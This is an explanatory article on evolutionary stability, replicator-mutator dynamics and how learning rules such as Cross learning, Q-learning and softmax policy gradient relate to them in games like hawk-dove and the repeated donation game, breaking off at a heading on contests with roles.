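# Evolutionary stability and learning agents: what replicator dynamics with mutation predict about AI strategies in repeated games

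## What do evolutionary stability and replicator-mutator dynamics mean?

Evolutionary game theory is the study of populations whose members play a game with one another. Strategies that earn more become more common, and researchers use the theory to predict which ones last. Biologists developed it in the 1970s to explain animal behaviour. Economists and later AI researchers adopted it, partly because it assumes so little about the players, who don't have to be rational or even know that they are playing a game.

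A strategy can "last" or "survive" in three senses. First, it may resist invasion, meaning that once everyone uses it, a newcomer with a different strategy does worse and dies out. This doesn't explain how the population came to use the strategy. Second, a strategy or a mixture of strategies may attract the dynamics, so that the population moves towards it from nearby and returns to it after a disturbance. Third, a strategy may survive because other agents see it doing well and copy it, which requires that agents copy at all. Among animals whose offspring inherit their behaviour, these properties mostly occur together. But a strategy can have one without the others, and this happens more easily among AI systems, most of which change by adjusting their own parameters rather than copying those of another system.

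### Nash equilibrium and the evolutionarily stable strategy

In a game between two players who have the same actions and the same payoffs, u(p, q) denotes the average payoff to strategy p against strategy q. A strategy can be pure (always the same action) or mixed (a probability for each action). A best reply to q is a strategy that earns at least as much against q as any other strategy does. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best reply to the other, so neither player gains by switching alone. The equilibrium is strict when each is the only best reply, so a player who switches alone loses. A mixed strategy cannot be part of a strict equilibrium, because if a mixture of two actions is a best reply, both actions must earn the same, and each is then a best reply too.

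Nash equilibrium is a little too weak for biology because it allows ties, and selection does not remove a mutant that earns exactly what the residents earn. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, used a stronger concept, the evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS). They wanted to explain why animals of the same species usually fight a "limited war" without serious injury, which biologists had often attributed to the good of the species. They showed, with game theory and computer simulation, that restraint also benefits the individual. *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) defines an ESS as a strategy that no mutant can outdo once the whole population uses it.

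The exact conditions follow from a short calculation, which Szabó and Fáth, in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, set out. Let almost everyone play p\* and a small fraction ε play the mutant strategy p. Any agent then meets p\* with probability 1 − ε and p with probability ε. The residents earn more than the mutants when

(1 − ε)[u(p\*, p\*) − u(p, p\*)] + ε[u(p\*, p) − u(p, p)] > 0.

When ε is tiny the first bracket decides the matter, unless it is zero, in which case the second does. So p\* is an ESS if, for every other strategy p, one of these holds:

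- u(p\*, p\*) > u(p, p\*), so the mutant does worse against the residents; or
- u(p\*, p\*) = u(p, p\*) and u(p\*, p) > u(p, p), so the mutant ties against the residents but does worse than they do against other mutants.

Every strict Nash equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy therefore gives an ESS, and every ESS is a Nash equilibrium. However, an ESS need not be a strict Nash equilibrium, and a Nash equilibrium need not give an ESS. In rock-paper-scissors with payoffs of 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, the only Nash equilibrium is to play each action a third of the time. Every mutant ties on average against this strategy, so nothing drives a mutant out and the game has no ESS.

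An ESS only has to resist one type of mutant at a time, and only while the mutants' share of the population stays below some barrier. Suppose agents choose between two conventions, and two agents who meet earn 2 if both use A, 1 if both use B, and nothing if they differ. B is an ESS, even though it is not the best convention available. Yet if a fraction ε switches to A, the switchers earn 2ε and the rest earn 1 − ε, so A earns more once over a third have switched. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) applies the same test to a league, a pool of AI policies that developers train against one another, and defines a stable pool as one that no single new policy can invade.

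### The replicator equation

The definition of an ESS contains no time. Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, added it. Write xᵢ for the share of the population using strategy i, fᵢ for what that strategy earns on average in the current population, and f̄ for the average over everyone. The replicator equation is

xᵢ′ = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄),

where the prime marks a rate of change. Taylor and Jonker got it from reproduction. If the number of agents using strategy i grows at rate fᵢ, the whole population grows at rate f̄, and the share of i grows at the difference.

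Copying gives the same equation, as Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003) explain in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*. Suppose each agent occasionally compares its payoff with that of a random other agent and, if the other earns more, switches to its strategy with a probability proportional to the gap. Users of j then become users of i at a rate proportional to xᵢxⱼ(fᵢ − fⱼ) when i earns more, and the reverse happens when i earns less. Summing over all j gives xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄) again, up to a constant that only sets the speed. This is the standard model of payoff-biased imitation, but the result depends on the copying rule. If agents switch to anyone who earns more, however small the gap, a strategy spreads when it beats the median payoff instead of the mean.

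Either way, a strategy whose share is zero stays at zero. Replicator dynamics sort the strategies already present and never invent one.

A population state is asymptotically stable if, after any small enough disturbance, the population stays close to it and eventually returns to it. The state's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which the population reaches it. In the conventions game, all-A and all-B are both asymptotically stable, and the border between their basins is where one third of the population uses A.

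An ESS is always asymptotically stable under the replicator equation. The argument, which Hofbauer and Sigmund summarise, uses the product of the shares xᵢ, each raised to the power pᵢ\*, the probability that the ESS gives to action i. This product is largest when the population's mixture equals p\*. Under the replicator equation, its logarithm changes at the rate u(p\*, x) − u(x, x), the payoff that p\* would get in the current population minus the population's average payoff. A strategy is an ESS exactly when this difference is positive at every other mixture nearby, so from a nearby start the product keeps rising until the population reaches p\*. If p\* uses every action, the difference is positive at every other mixture, and the population reaches p\* from any start in which every action is present.

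The converse fails, as Taylor and Jonker's counterexample shows: a state can attract nearby populations without resisting invasion. Their game has three strategies, which earn (2, 1, 5), (5, 1, 0) and (1, 4, 3) against opponents using strategies 1, 2 and 3. When the shares are 15, 11 and 9 out of 35, all three earn 86/35, about 2.46, and the population is at rest. A group that plays strategies 1 and 2 in the ratio 18 to 17 also earns 86/35 against the residents, so the two tie. But the group averages about 2.26 against itself, while the residents average about 2.24 against it, so the second ESS condition fails and the group can invade.

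The population still spirals back to the rest point, because users of strategy 2 in the invading group earn far more than users of strategy 1, and the group loses its 18-to-17 ratio as soon as it starts to grow. Taylor and Jonker concluded that such a state is safe as long as everyone acts alone, but vulnerable to a group that shares its gains so as to hold its proportions. A single agent that randomises in the ratio 18 to 17 holds those proportions without any sharing. The ESS conditions are therefore the more demanding test for policies that randomise, as many AI policies do, and often the relevant one. With only two actions, however, a state is an ESS exactly when it is asymptotically stable.

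The theorem holds in continuous time but can fail when the population changes in discrete generations. In the same paper, Taylor and Jonker gave a game in which such a population overshoots its ESS at every step and never settles there.

### Adding mutation

Mutation puts back what replicator dynamics leave out. The older way of writing it uses a matrix. Let qᵢⱼ be the chance that a copy of strategy j comes out as strategy i. Then

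xᵢ′ = Σⱼ qᵢⱼ xⱼ fⱼ − xᵢ f̄.

If copying is perfect, the replicator-mutator equation reduces to the replicator equation. If it is not, some copies of each strategy turn into other strategies, and successful strategies produce more of these mutants because they make more copies. Adding the same constant to everyone's payoff therefore changes the dynamics, which it would not do in the replicator equation.

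Bauer, Broom and Alonso (2019), in *The Stabilisation of Equilibria in Evolutionary Game Dynamics through Mutation*, derived a simpler form. They gave every strategy a large background payoff, so that differences in payoff matter only slightly, and made mutation rare to the same degree. In that limit the leak no longer depends on payoff. If the place where a mutant lands also does not depend on where it came from, what remains is

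xᵢ′ = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄) + M(cᵢ − xᵢ).

M is the mutation rate and cᵢ is the fraction of mutants that adopt strategy i. The new term pulls the population towards the mix c with strength M, regardless of payoffs. From here on, "replicator-mutator dynamics" means this additive version. Bauer and colleagues wrote it for several populations, each with its own shares, and the form for one population is the same. As long as M is above zero and every strategy gets some of the mutants, no strategy goes extinct.

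### Hawk-dove in one population

The classic example is the hawk-dove game. Two animals meet over a prize worth 2. A hawk fights for it and a dove backs off. When two hawks meet, one wins the prize and the other is injured and loses 4, so each gets (2 − 4)/2 = −1 on average. Two doves split the prize.

| Payoff to the row player | against a hawk | against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

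Let x be the share of hawks. A hawk earns −x + 2(1 − x) = 2 − 3x on average and a dove earns 1 − x, so the hawk's advantage is 1 − 2x. With two strategies the replicator equation reduces to x(1 − x) times that advantage:

x′ = x(1 − x)(1 − 2x).

When hawks make up less than half the population, they mostly meet doves, and their share grows. When they make up more than half, they mostly injure one another, and their share falls. All-hawk and all-dove populations are also rest points, but a few animals of the other type are enough to move the population away from either. Any population that contains both types moves toward the half-and-half mixture, and small deviations from it shrink in proportion to e^(−t/2).

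This mixture is also an ESS. Every strategy earns 1/2 against it, so the equilibrium is not strict and its stability depends on the second ESS condition. Against a mutant that plays hawk with probability p, the mixture earns (1 − 2p)²/2 more than the mutant earns against itself, which is positive unless p is 1/2. The mixture is therefore stable only because mutants do worse when they meet each other, which requires them to belong to the same population. Two agents that each learn separately do not stay at this mixture. Everyone earns 1/2 at the mixture, while everyone in a population of doves would earn 1.

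A half-and-half mix of hawk and dove can mean that half the animals always play hawk and the other half always play dove, or that every animal chooses between the two at random with equal probability. The average payoffs are the same in both cases, but the equation for x describes the first.

Mutation can move the resting point. If mutants are equally likely to be hawks or doves, the population still rests at half hawks. If M is 0.1 and nine mutants in ten are hawks, it settles at about 57 per cent hawks, where selection against the surplus hawks balances the inflow from mutation.

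### The donation game and its strategies

Most of the argument about cooperation concerns a different game, the donation game, in which each player chooses whether to cooperate. Cooperating lowers that player's payoff by c and raises the other player's by b, with b greater than c. (This c is unrelated to the landing shares cᵢ.) Two cooperators earn b − c each and two defectors earn nothing. But defecting earns a player c more than cooperating, whatever the other player does, so defection is a strict Nash equilibrium and an ESS of the game played once. Selection constantly works against cooperators, and only mutation keeps a few in the population. With c = 1, a mutation rate of 0.01 and half of all mutants cooperating, they make up about half of one per cent of it.

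In a repeated game, a player can respond to what the other player did in earlier rounds. A memory-one strategy sets the probability of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. A reactive strategy is a memory-one strategy that ignores the player's own last move, so two numbers describe it: p, the probability of cooperating after the other player cooperated, and q, the probability after the other player defected. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, call p reciprocity and q forgiveness. The four strategies that come up repeatedly are all points in the square of possible values of p and q.

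| Strategy | p | q | How often two copies cooperate if 1 move in 1,000 goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD, always defect | 0 | 0 | 0.1% |
| ALLC, always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 99.9% |
| TFT, tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| GTFT, generous tit-for-tat | 1 | between 0 and 1 (here ½) | 99.8% |

Occasional slips explain the surprising figure for TFT. Two TFT players who start by cooperating and never slip cooperate forever. But after a single slip they take turns defecting in retaliation, and only another slip can end this. If e is the chance of a slip, the long-run rate of cooperation x has to satisfy x = (1 − e)x + e(1 − x), which gives one half for any e above zero. GTFT forgives some defections, so it can end the retaliation without another slip. Models of repeated games nearly always include a small error rate because even rare slips can change the outcome this much. For a related reason, Wolfe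 and Plotkin keep p and q a little away from 0 and 1, so that the long-run payoff does not depend on how the first round went.

### Copying a better strategy and climbing one's own gradient

AI researchers say "policy" where game theorists say "strategy". A policy is a rule that turns what an agent observes into a probability for each possible action, and the rule is set by adjustable numbers called parameters. A reactive strategy is a policy with two parameters, and a large neural network is one with billions. The payoff gradient lists, for each parameter, how fast the agent's own payoff would rise if that parameter went up slightly while the other agents' policies stayed the same. Gradient ascent repeatedly moves all the parameters a short way in the direction of the gradient, and the learning rate sets the length of each step.

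An imitator compares its payoff with another agent's, while a gradient learner compares its payoff with what it would get after slightly changing its own strategy, so it doesn't need to know how others are doing. An imitator can switch to a very different strategy in one move, but only if someone already uses that strategy. A gradient learner can reach strategies nobody has tried, provided that every small step on the way raises its payoff. Despite these differences, some learning rules follow the replicator equation. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) traces this connection to work from the late 1990s. But imitation and gradient learning can also push the same agent in opposite directions.

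For example, a large population might play the repeated donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, where 40% are reciprocators with p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, and 60% are near-defectors who cooperate 10% of the time whatever happens. Under Wolfe and Plotkin's payoff formula, a reciprocator earns 0.5 against another reciprocator and 0.02 against a near-defector. A near-defector earns 0.26 against a reciprocator and 0.1 against another near-defector. Averaged over the population, reciprocators earn 0.212 and near-defectors earn 0.164, so under payoff-biased imitation, near-defectors turn into reciprocators and cooperation spreads.

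If the near-defectors follow their gradients instead, they cooperate even less than before, although the reciprocators around them are earning more. Wolfe and Plotkin show that an extra unit of cooperation lowers a player's payoff by c and returns b times the opponent's degree of reciprocity, p − q. Against a reciprocator, the net gain is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. Against another near-defector, the player gets nothing back and loses 1. In a population of 40% reciprocators and 60% near-defectors, a near-defector that raises both its parameters together therefore loses an average of 0.36 per unit. Raising either parameter alone also lowers its payoff.

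## Do learning agents follow the same equation as natural selection?

The replicator equation can describe a single agent as well as a population if xᵢ is the probability that the agent takes action i, instead of the share of a population that uses strategy i. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning* (Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues, 2015) matches the agent's policy to the make-up of the population, each action to a type of individual, and reward to fitness. The agent's learning rule determines whether its probabilities change the way a population's shares do.

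Agents that use a simple rule called Cross learning follow the replicator equation, which also describes natural selection. A form of Q-learning follows the same equation with an extra term that resembles mutation. Softmax policy gradient, which is closest to how developers train large AI models, follows a different equation, and a rare action can take many times longer to spread.

### Cross learning

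The economist John Cross proposed the following learning rule in 1973. The agent plays an action i, receives a payoff r between 0 and 1, and shifts its probabilities a fraction αr of the way towards always playing i, where α is the learning rate. The probability xᵢ of playing i rises by αr(1 − xᵢ), the probability xⱼ of each other action j falls by αrxⱼ, and the total stays at 1. The agent never compares actions, so even a poor action becomes more likely after the agent plays it, as long as its payoff is above zero.

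The comparison only appears in the average. Let uᵢ be the expected payoff of action i and ū the agent's expected payoff over all its actions. With probability xᵢ the agent plays i, which raises xᵢ, and with probability xⱼ it plays some other action j, which lowers it. The expected change in xᵢ is

xᵢ · αuᵢ(1 − xᵢ) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ xⱼ · αuⱼxᵢ = αxᵢ(uᵢ − ū),

which is α times the right-hand side of the replicator equation. For example, say action A pays 0.9 and has probability 0.2, action B pays 0.4, and α is 0.1. Playing A raises A's probability by 0.072, and playing B lowers it by only 0.008. But the agent plays B four times as often, so the expected change is 0.2 × 0.072 − 0.8 × 0.008 = 0.008. The replicator equation gives the same number, 0.1 × 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.5).

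A run of luck could carry the agent far from the path its average direction predicts. Börgers and Sarin proved in 1997 that as α shrinks, with time rescaled to match, the agent's actual path converges to the solution of the replicator equation. When two agents learn against each other, each follows its own replicator equation, with payoffs that depend on the other's current probabilities. Bloembergen and colleagues simulated pairs of Cross learners with α = 0.001 in the prisoner's dilemma and two other small games, and the paths lay on the predicted curves.

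The theorem covers any fixed stretch of time, as *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* explains, but not the indefinite future of a learner whose steps stay the same size. For example, if two actions both pay 0.5, the replicator equation leaves their probabilities unchanged. A Cross learner's probabilities still move up or down after every play, with no tendency either way, and in the long run they end up at 0 or 1. Biologists call the same effect in small populations genetic drift.

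### Q-learning and its entropy term

Most learning rules don't adjust probabilities directly. They keep a score zᵢ for each action and turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes xᵢ proportional to e^(zᵢ). Differentiating the softmax gives an identity that works for all of these rules:

xᵢ′ = xᵢ(zᵢ′ − Σₖ xₖzₖ′).

An action gains probability when its score rises faster than the average rate across all actions, weighted by their probabilities. In the simplest case, each score is the total its action would have earned so far, so zᵢ′ = uᵢ and the identity becomes the replicator equation. Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2015) call this rule exponential weights in *Inertial Game Dynamics and Applications to Constrained Optimization*, and computer scientists also call it Hedge.

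A Q-learner keeps a running estimate Qᵢ of each action's payoff and, after playing the action, moves the estimate a fraction α of the way towards the payoff it got. (In games with several situations it also counts future payoffs, which isn't necessary in a one-shot game.) With Boltzmann exploration, its scores are Qᵢ/T. The temperature T sets how much the agent explores. At a high temperature it plays all actions about equally often, and at a low one it nearly always plays the action with the highest estimate.

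Suppose the steps are small and every estimate moves towards its action's expected payoff, so that Qᵢ′ = α(uᵢ − Qᵢ). The identity then gives

xᵢ′ = (α/T) xᵢ[(uᵢ − ū) − (Qᵢ − Σₖ xₖQₖ)].

The softmax also works backwards: Qᵢ equals T ln xᵢ plus a constant that is the same for every action. The constant cancels, and with time measured in units of T/α, what remains is

xᵢ′ = xᵢ(uᵢ − ū) + T xᵢ Σₖ xₖ ln(xₖ/xᵢ).

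Sato and Crutchfield published this limit in 2003, as did Tuyls and colleagues. *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (Yang, Piliouras and Basanta, 2018) derives it and shows what the second term does by itself. If all payoffs are zero, the policy's entropy, −Σ xᵢ ln xᵢ, which measures how random the agent's choices are, rises until every action is equally likely. The first term is selection. The second pushes towards variety whatever the payoffs are, which is why researchers liken exploration to mutation.

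In a learner, though, the second term comes from forgetting. Exponential weights keep every past payoff, so the gap between a good action's score and a bad one's grows without limit. A Q-learner gives old payoffs less and less weight, so in the long run its estimates can't differ by more than the payoffs do. If one action's payoff is always 1 higher than the other's, the learner never stops playing the worse one. Its probability settles at 1/(1 + e^(1/T)), which is 27% when T is 1 and 0.7% when T is 0.2.

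The entropy term also differs from the additive mutation term M(cᵢ − xᵢ) in how fast it raises the probability of rare actions. If one of two actions has probability 0.001 and mutants are split evenly, mutation with M = 0.1 adds about 0.05 per unit of time to that probability, while the entropy term with T = 0.1 adds about 0.0007. Because the entropy term contains a factor xᵢ, it cannot bring back an action whose probability is zero, as mutation can. In *Mutation-bias learning*, Bauer, West and colleagues (2026) get the additive form from a learning agent by slightly modifying Cross learning.

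The derivation for Q-learning assumed that the agent updates all its estimates at the same time. A real Q-learner updates only the estimate for the action it has just played, so the estimate for action i changes at an average rate of αxᵢ(uᵢ − Qᵢ), and estimates for rarely played actions become outdated. In 2010 Kaisers and Tuyls proposed frequency-adjusted Q-learning, in which the agent divides each update step by xᵢ to compensate. According to Bloembergen and colleagues, this version follows the equation precisely, while plain Q-learning follows it only approximately.

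The adjustment works only if the step size α is much smaller than the rarest action's probability. If α is 0.01 and an action has probability 0.001, dividing α by that probability gives a step ten times the size of the error, and the estimate overshoots. Hussain and Belardinelli (2024), in *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks*, avoid the problem by updating every action with its expected reward, but an agent can do that only if it knows what the actions it didn't take would have earned.

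### Softmax policy gradient and its extra factor

Softmax policy gradient also keeps one score per action, but here the scores are the agent's parameters, and they follow the payoff gradient. The expected payoff is ū = Σₖ xₖuₖ. Raising zᵢ slightly makes xᵢ grow at the rate xᵢ(1 − xᵢ) and makes every other xₖ shrink at the rate xₖxᵢ. As long as the other agents' strategies stay fixed, the payoffs uₖ do too, so

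∂ū/∂zᵢ = xᵢ(1 − xᵢ)uᵢ − Σₖ≠ᵢ xₖxᵢuₖ = xᵢ(uᵢ − ū).

This has the same form as the replicator equation, a parallel that Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2024), in *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning*, point out. But it is the speed of the parameter, not of the probability. To get the probability, one has to put zᵢ′ = xᵢ(uᵢ − ū) into the softmax identity, which multiplies by xᵢ a second time:

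xᵢ′ = xᵢ[xᵢ(uᵢ − ū) − Σₖ xₖ²(uₖ − ū)].

Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) derive both equations in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* lists softmax policy gradient as the counterpart of multiplicative weights, another name for Hedge, although Hedge's scores lack the factor xᵢ. In *The evolutionary dynamics of soft-max policy gradient in multi-agent settings*, Bernasconi, Cacciamani and colleagues (2025) write that most multi-agent learning rules follow slight variants of the replicator dynamics that keep its properties, but they treat policy gradient as an exception.

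With three or more actions, the extra factor can reverse the direction of change. Suppose an agent plays three actions with probabilities 1%, 59% and 40%, and their payoffs are 3, 2 and 0. The average payoff is 1.21. Under the replicator equation, the best action's probability grows at a rate of 1.79 per unit of time. Under policy gradient, it shrinks at a rate of about 0.06, because the second action is also above average and its parameter rises much faster. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best action's probability still approaches 1 eventually if the payoffs never change. In a game, the other players may change their strategies long before that happens.

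Policy gradient also differs from the replicator equation when two actions have equal payoffs. Under the replicator equation, the two grow at the same rate, so the ratio between them never changes. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that under policy gradient, if the two are tied for best and some other action pays less, the one that starts out more common keeps growing relative to the other. They leave open how far this goes, but in their model the ratio grows without limit, though slowly. The gradient never changes the sum of the parameters, so as the parameters of the worse actions fall without limit, that of the more common tied action must rise without limit. The difference in e^(−z) between the two tied actions, where z is an action's parameter, stays constant, so the less common one's share shrinks toward zero.

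### How long a better action takes to spread

The equations are simple enough to solve when there are two actions and one always pays 1 more than the other. Let x be the probability of the better action. That action pays 1 − x more than the agent's average, and the other pays x less, so the replicator equation becomes x′ = x(1 − x) and policy gradient becomes x′ = 2x²(1 − x)². The one-shot donation game with c = 1 is an example, with defection as the better action.

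If an agent initially chooses the better action with probability x, that probability reaches one half after ln((1 − x)/x) units of time under the replicator equation. Under policy gradient, it takes (1/x − 1/(1 − x))/2 units longer.

| Starting probability of the better action | Time to reach one half, replicator equation | Time to reach one half, policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 6.6 |
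| 0.01 | 4.6 | 54 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 506 |
| 0.000001 | 13.8 | about 500,000 |

A higher learning rate does not close the gap, because it speeds up policy gradient by the same factor at every x. Policy gradient moves at 2x(1 − x) times the speed of the replicator equation, and that ratio goes to zero as the action gets rarer.

Suppose two agents play the one-shot donation game repeatedly, ignore earlier rounds, and start by cooperating 99.9% of the time. If they follow the replicator equation, they defect 99.9% of the time after about 14 units of time, whereas if they follow policy gradient, they still cooperate more than 99.8% of the time after 100 units. The policy gradient agents have been moving away from cooperation at every step, but someone who stopped the run at that point might well conclude that cooperation was stable.

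Policy gradient is also slow to eliminate the last traces of a bad action. The action's probability eventually falls only like 1/(2t), compared with e^(−t) under the replicator equation. A strategy can therefore persist for a long time in gradient learners even if it has no resistance to invasion.

### Natural gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics

The replicator equation is a form of gradient ascent that differs from ordinary policy gradient only in how it measures the length of a step. Ordinary policy gradient moves in the direction that raises payoff most per unit of change in the parameters, while natural gradient measures change in the probabilities, where the squared length of a small change is Σ (dxᵢ)²/xᵢ. Doubling the odds of an action with probability 0.001 hardly changes what the agent does, so it is a short step under natural gradient. Under ordinary policy gradient, it is as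 long a step as doubling the odds of an action that the agent plays half the time.

Barzdukas and colleagues show that, for a softmax policy, this correction exactly cancels the extra factor. This leaves zᵢ′ = uᵢ, up to a constant that doesn't affect the probabilities, and the softmax identity turns that into the replicator equation. Laraki and Mertikopoulos start from the replicator equation and show the same connection, that each player moves in the direction that increases its own payoff fastest when distances are measured by the Shahshahani metric.

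Natural gradient takes a lot of computation for a neural network, because it requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter. Hennes and colleagues proposed a shortcut, Neural Replicator Dynamics, which they describe as a one-line change to policy gradient. The network still computes a score for each action, but the update skips the derivative of the softmax and changes each score directly by uᵢ − ū. This applies the natural gradient at the softmax and the ordinary gradient everywhere else. If every action has its own score, the update again gives the replicator equation.

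Their experiments, now seven years old, show how the extra factor slows learning when conditions change. In one, an agent plays matching pennies, which it wins by showing the same side of a coin as its opponent. The opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. By the switch, a policy gradient agent almost never plays tails, so the parameter for tails barely moves. Its regret, the amount by which it falls short of always playing the best single action, grew roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. When Hennes and colleagues added a third action that always loses, regret grew in direct proportion to the number of rounds. With Hedge, regret stayed constant.

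They also trained small neural networks on two simplified forms of poker and a bidding card game, and reversed the sign of all rewards partway through training. In all three games, Neural Replicator Dynamics got closer to a Nash equilibrium than policy gradient did, and got there sooner. The networks had only two layers and the comparison was with plain policy gradient, so the results are good evidence that the extra factor matters but weak evidence about which method would perform best today.

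### Beyond small steps and separate scores

All of these equations use expected payoffs, but most agents see only the payoffs of the actions they played. To estimate an update for action i from such samples, an agent has to divide by xᵢ, the probability of playing i. In policy gradient, the extra factor xᵢ cancels this division, as Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics*. Neural Replicator Dynamics lacks that factor, so its updates are noisier, and the payoff from one play of an action with probability 0.001 is multiplied by a thousand. Policy gradient is thus slow partly because it doesn't give a few samples of a rare action so much weight. A population has less of this problem, because a mutation carried by one in a thousand of a million agents is still tested a thousand times in every round.

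Sampling also makes progress uneven. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) gives a formula for the size of a single update. For a given payoff advantage, updates are largest when the agent plays a rare action while another one dominates. An agent that plays the better action with probability 0.001 has a 37% chance of never trying it in 1,000 plays. The smooth curve that gives the 506 time units is an average over long pauses and sudden jumps.

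Large steps can change the agents' path as well as their speed. Two agents that follow the replicator equation in rock-paper-scissors circle the equilibrium at a constant distance. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* reports a simulation of the same game with multiplicative weights and a step size of 0.1. The agents started near the equilibrium and spiralled outwards, and after 2,000 steps the first agent's probability of playing rock had fallen from 0.40 to 0.14.

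In a neural network, the scores also share parameters, so an update that raises one score changes others, including those for situations the agent wasn't in. Barzdukas and colleagues created a clear example with Gemma 3 1B, a small language model. They first trained it to respond to multiple-choice questions as "Alice" about half the time and as "Bob" the other half. Alice answered correctly when a question was labelled A and refused when it was labelled B, and Bob did the reverse. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on only the questions labelled A, and rewarded only correct answers.

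The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on label A and fell from 40% to zero on label B, although the questions were the same. It behaved much like a population of two strategies under selection, but only because its first round of training had made it a mixture of two. An ordinary network may not be such a mixture.

The last gap matters most for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a one-shot game, an agent's probabilities over actions are also its probabilities over pure strategies, so they can be matched to the strategies' shares of a population. In the repeated game, a population may contain ALLD, TFT and GTFT, and selection acts on each as a whole. A single learner usually doesn't assign probabilities to such strategies. If it plays a memory-one strategy, it adjusts each of the four cooperation probabilities separately.

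How fast each probability in the agent's strategy changes depends on how often the agent faces the outcome it applies to. *Convergence and Price of Anarchy Guarantees of the Softmax Policy Gradient* (2022) derives the gradient for a class of games with many situations. It has the same form as before, an action's probability times its payoff advantage, but is also multiplied by how often the agent visits the situation. Two GTFT players who make a mistake once in 1,000 moves see the other defect in about one round in 500. Their willingness to forgive therefore gets about a five-hundredth of the weight it would have if they faced defection in every round.

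## Does an evolutionarily stable strategy stay stable when each agent learns for itself?

Whether an ESS stays stable depends on how many separate learners there are. A policy that trains against copies of itself behaves like a single population, in which an ESS is generally stable. When agents learn separately, each behaves like its own population. Under the learning rules that researchers have analysed, an equilibrium between separate learners attracts nearby play only if it is strict. A mixed ESS, such as the half-and-half mixture in hawk-dove, is never strict, so it does not attract nearby play under these rules.

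### One policy or several

In self-play, both players in a hawk-dove game play hawk with the same probability x. Each update treats the opponent's policy as fixed but also changes it, because the opponent is a copy of the learner. Hawk's advantage over dove is therefore 1 − 2x, as in the animal population, and x settles at one half under both the replicator equation and softmax policy gradient.

The outcome depends on treating the opponent as fixed. If a developer computed the gradient through both copies at once, the policy would maximise each copy's payoff against the other, 1 − 2x², and learn always to play dove.

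Here, "self-play" always means one policy playing against copies of itself. Its meaning varies between papers. Bernasconi and colleagues used it for one population in a 2022 abstract, but for several populations learning side by side in the 2025 journal version.

For one population, the stability theorem for the replicator equation has counterparts for learning rules. *Evolutionary stability implies asymptotic stability under multiplicative weights* (2016) gives one for Hedge in discrete steps, if the steps are small enough. In *On the Evolutionary Dynamics of Soft-Max Policy Gradient in Multi-Agent Games*, the 2022 workshop version of their work, Bernasconi, Cacciamani and colleagues proved that every fully mixed ESS is asymptotically stable under softmax policy gradient.

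The extra factor in policy gradient does not make a fully mixed ESS unstable. Let A be the payoff matrix, and let J be the matrix with xᵢ(1 − xᵢ) on the diagonal and −xᵢxⱼ everywhere else. The replicator equation is then x′ = JAx, and policy gradient is x′ = J²Ax. Under policy gradient, a small displacement d from the ESS changes at the rate d′ = J²Ad. The squared distance from the ESS, measured as dᵀJ⁻²d, changes at the rate 2dᵀAd, which is negative for every nonzero d by the definition of a fully mixed ESS. The distance therefore keeps falling, and policy gradient returns to the same ESS as the replicator equation, though by a different path.

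### Hawk-dove with two learners

Now let two agents learn separately, and let x and y be their probabilities of playing hawk. Hawk's advantage for each agent now depends on the other agent's probability. If both follow the replicator equation,

x′ = x(1 − x)(1 − 2y),
y′ = y(1 − y)(1 − 2x).

Both rates are still zero at x = y = 1/2. Close to that point, write x = 1/2 + a and y = 1/2 + b. To first order, a′ = −b/2 and b′ = −a/2. Adding and subtracting these gives

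(a + b)′ = −(a + b)/2,
(a − b)′ = +(a − b)/2.

The system's eigenvalues are −1/2 and +1/2. If both agents are too hawkish by the same amount, the error shrinks in proportion to e^(−t/2), as it does in one population. But any difference between the agents grows in proportion to e^(t/2). The mixture is therefore a saddle, a rest point that attracts from one direction and repels in another.

Suppose the first agent drifts up to 60% hawk. Its payoff stays the same, because every strategy earns 1/2 against an opponent at the mixture. The second agent now gets 0.2 from hawk and 0.4 from dove, so it moves towards dove. Hawk then earns the first agent more than dove does, so the first agent moves further from the mixture.

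If the agents have equal learning rates, the one that starts out more hawkish ends up always playing hawk, and the other always playing dove. If they start out playing hawk 51% and 49% of the time, they reach 99% and 1% after about 11 units of time. Under softmax policy gradient this takes about 71 units, but the direction is the same because, with two actions, the extra factor changes only the speed. The hawk then earns 2 and the dove earns nothing. Their average payoff is 1, twice what each would get at the mixture, though the dove gets less than it would there.

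Two agents that start with identical probabilities and follow exact gradients stay together and reach the mixture, but any sampling noise separates them.

Self-play can also lead to this outcome if the policy observes whether it is player 1 or player 2 and has a separate hawk probability for each seat. The two probabilities then follow the two-learner equations at half speed, since the policy spends half its time in each seat. It learns to play hawk in one seat and dove in the other. A mixed ESS is therefore stable in self-play only if the policy cannot tell the seats apart.

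### Contests with roles

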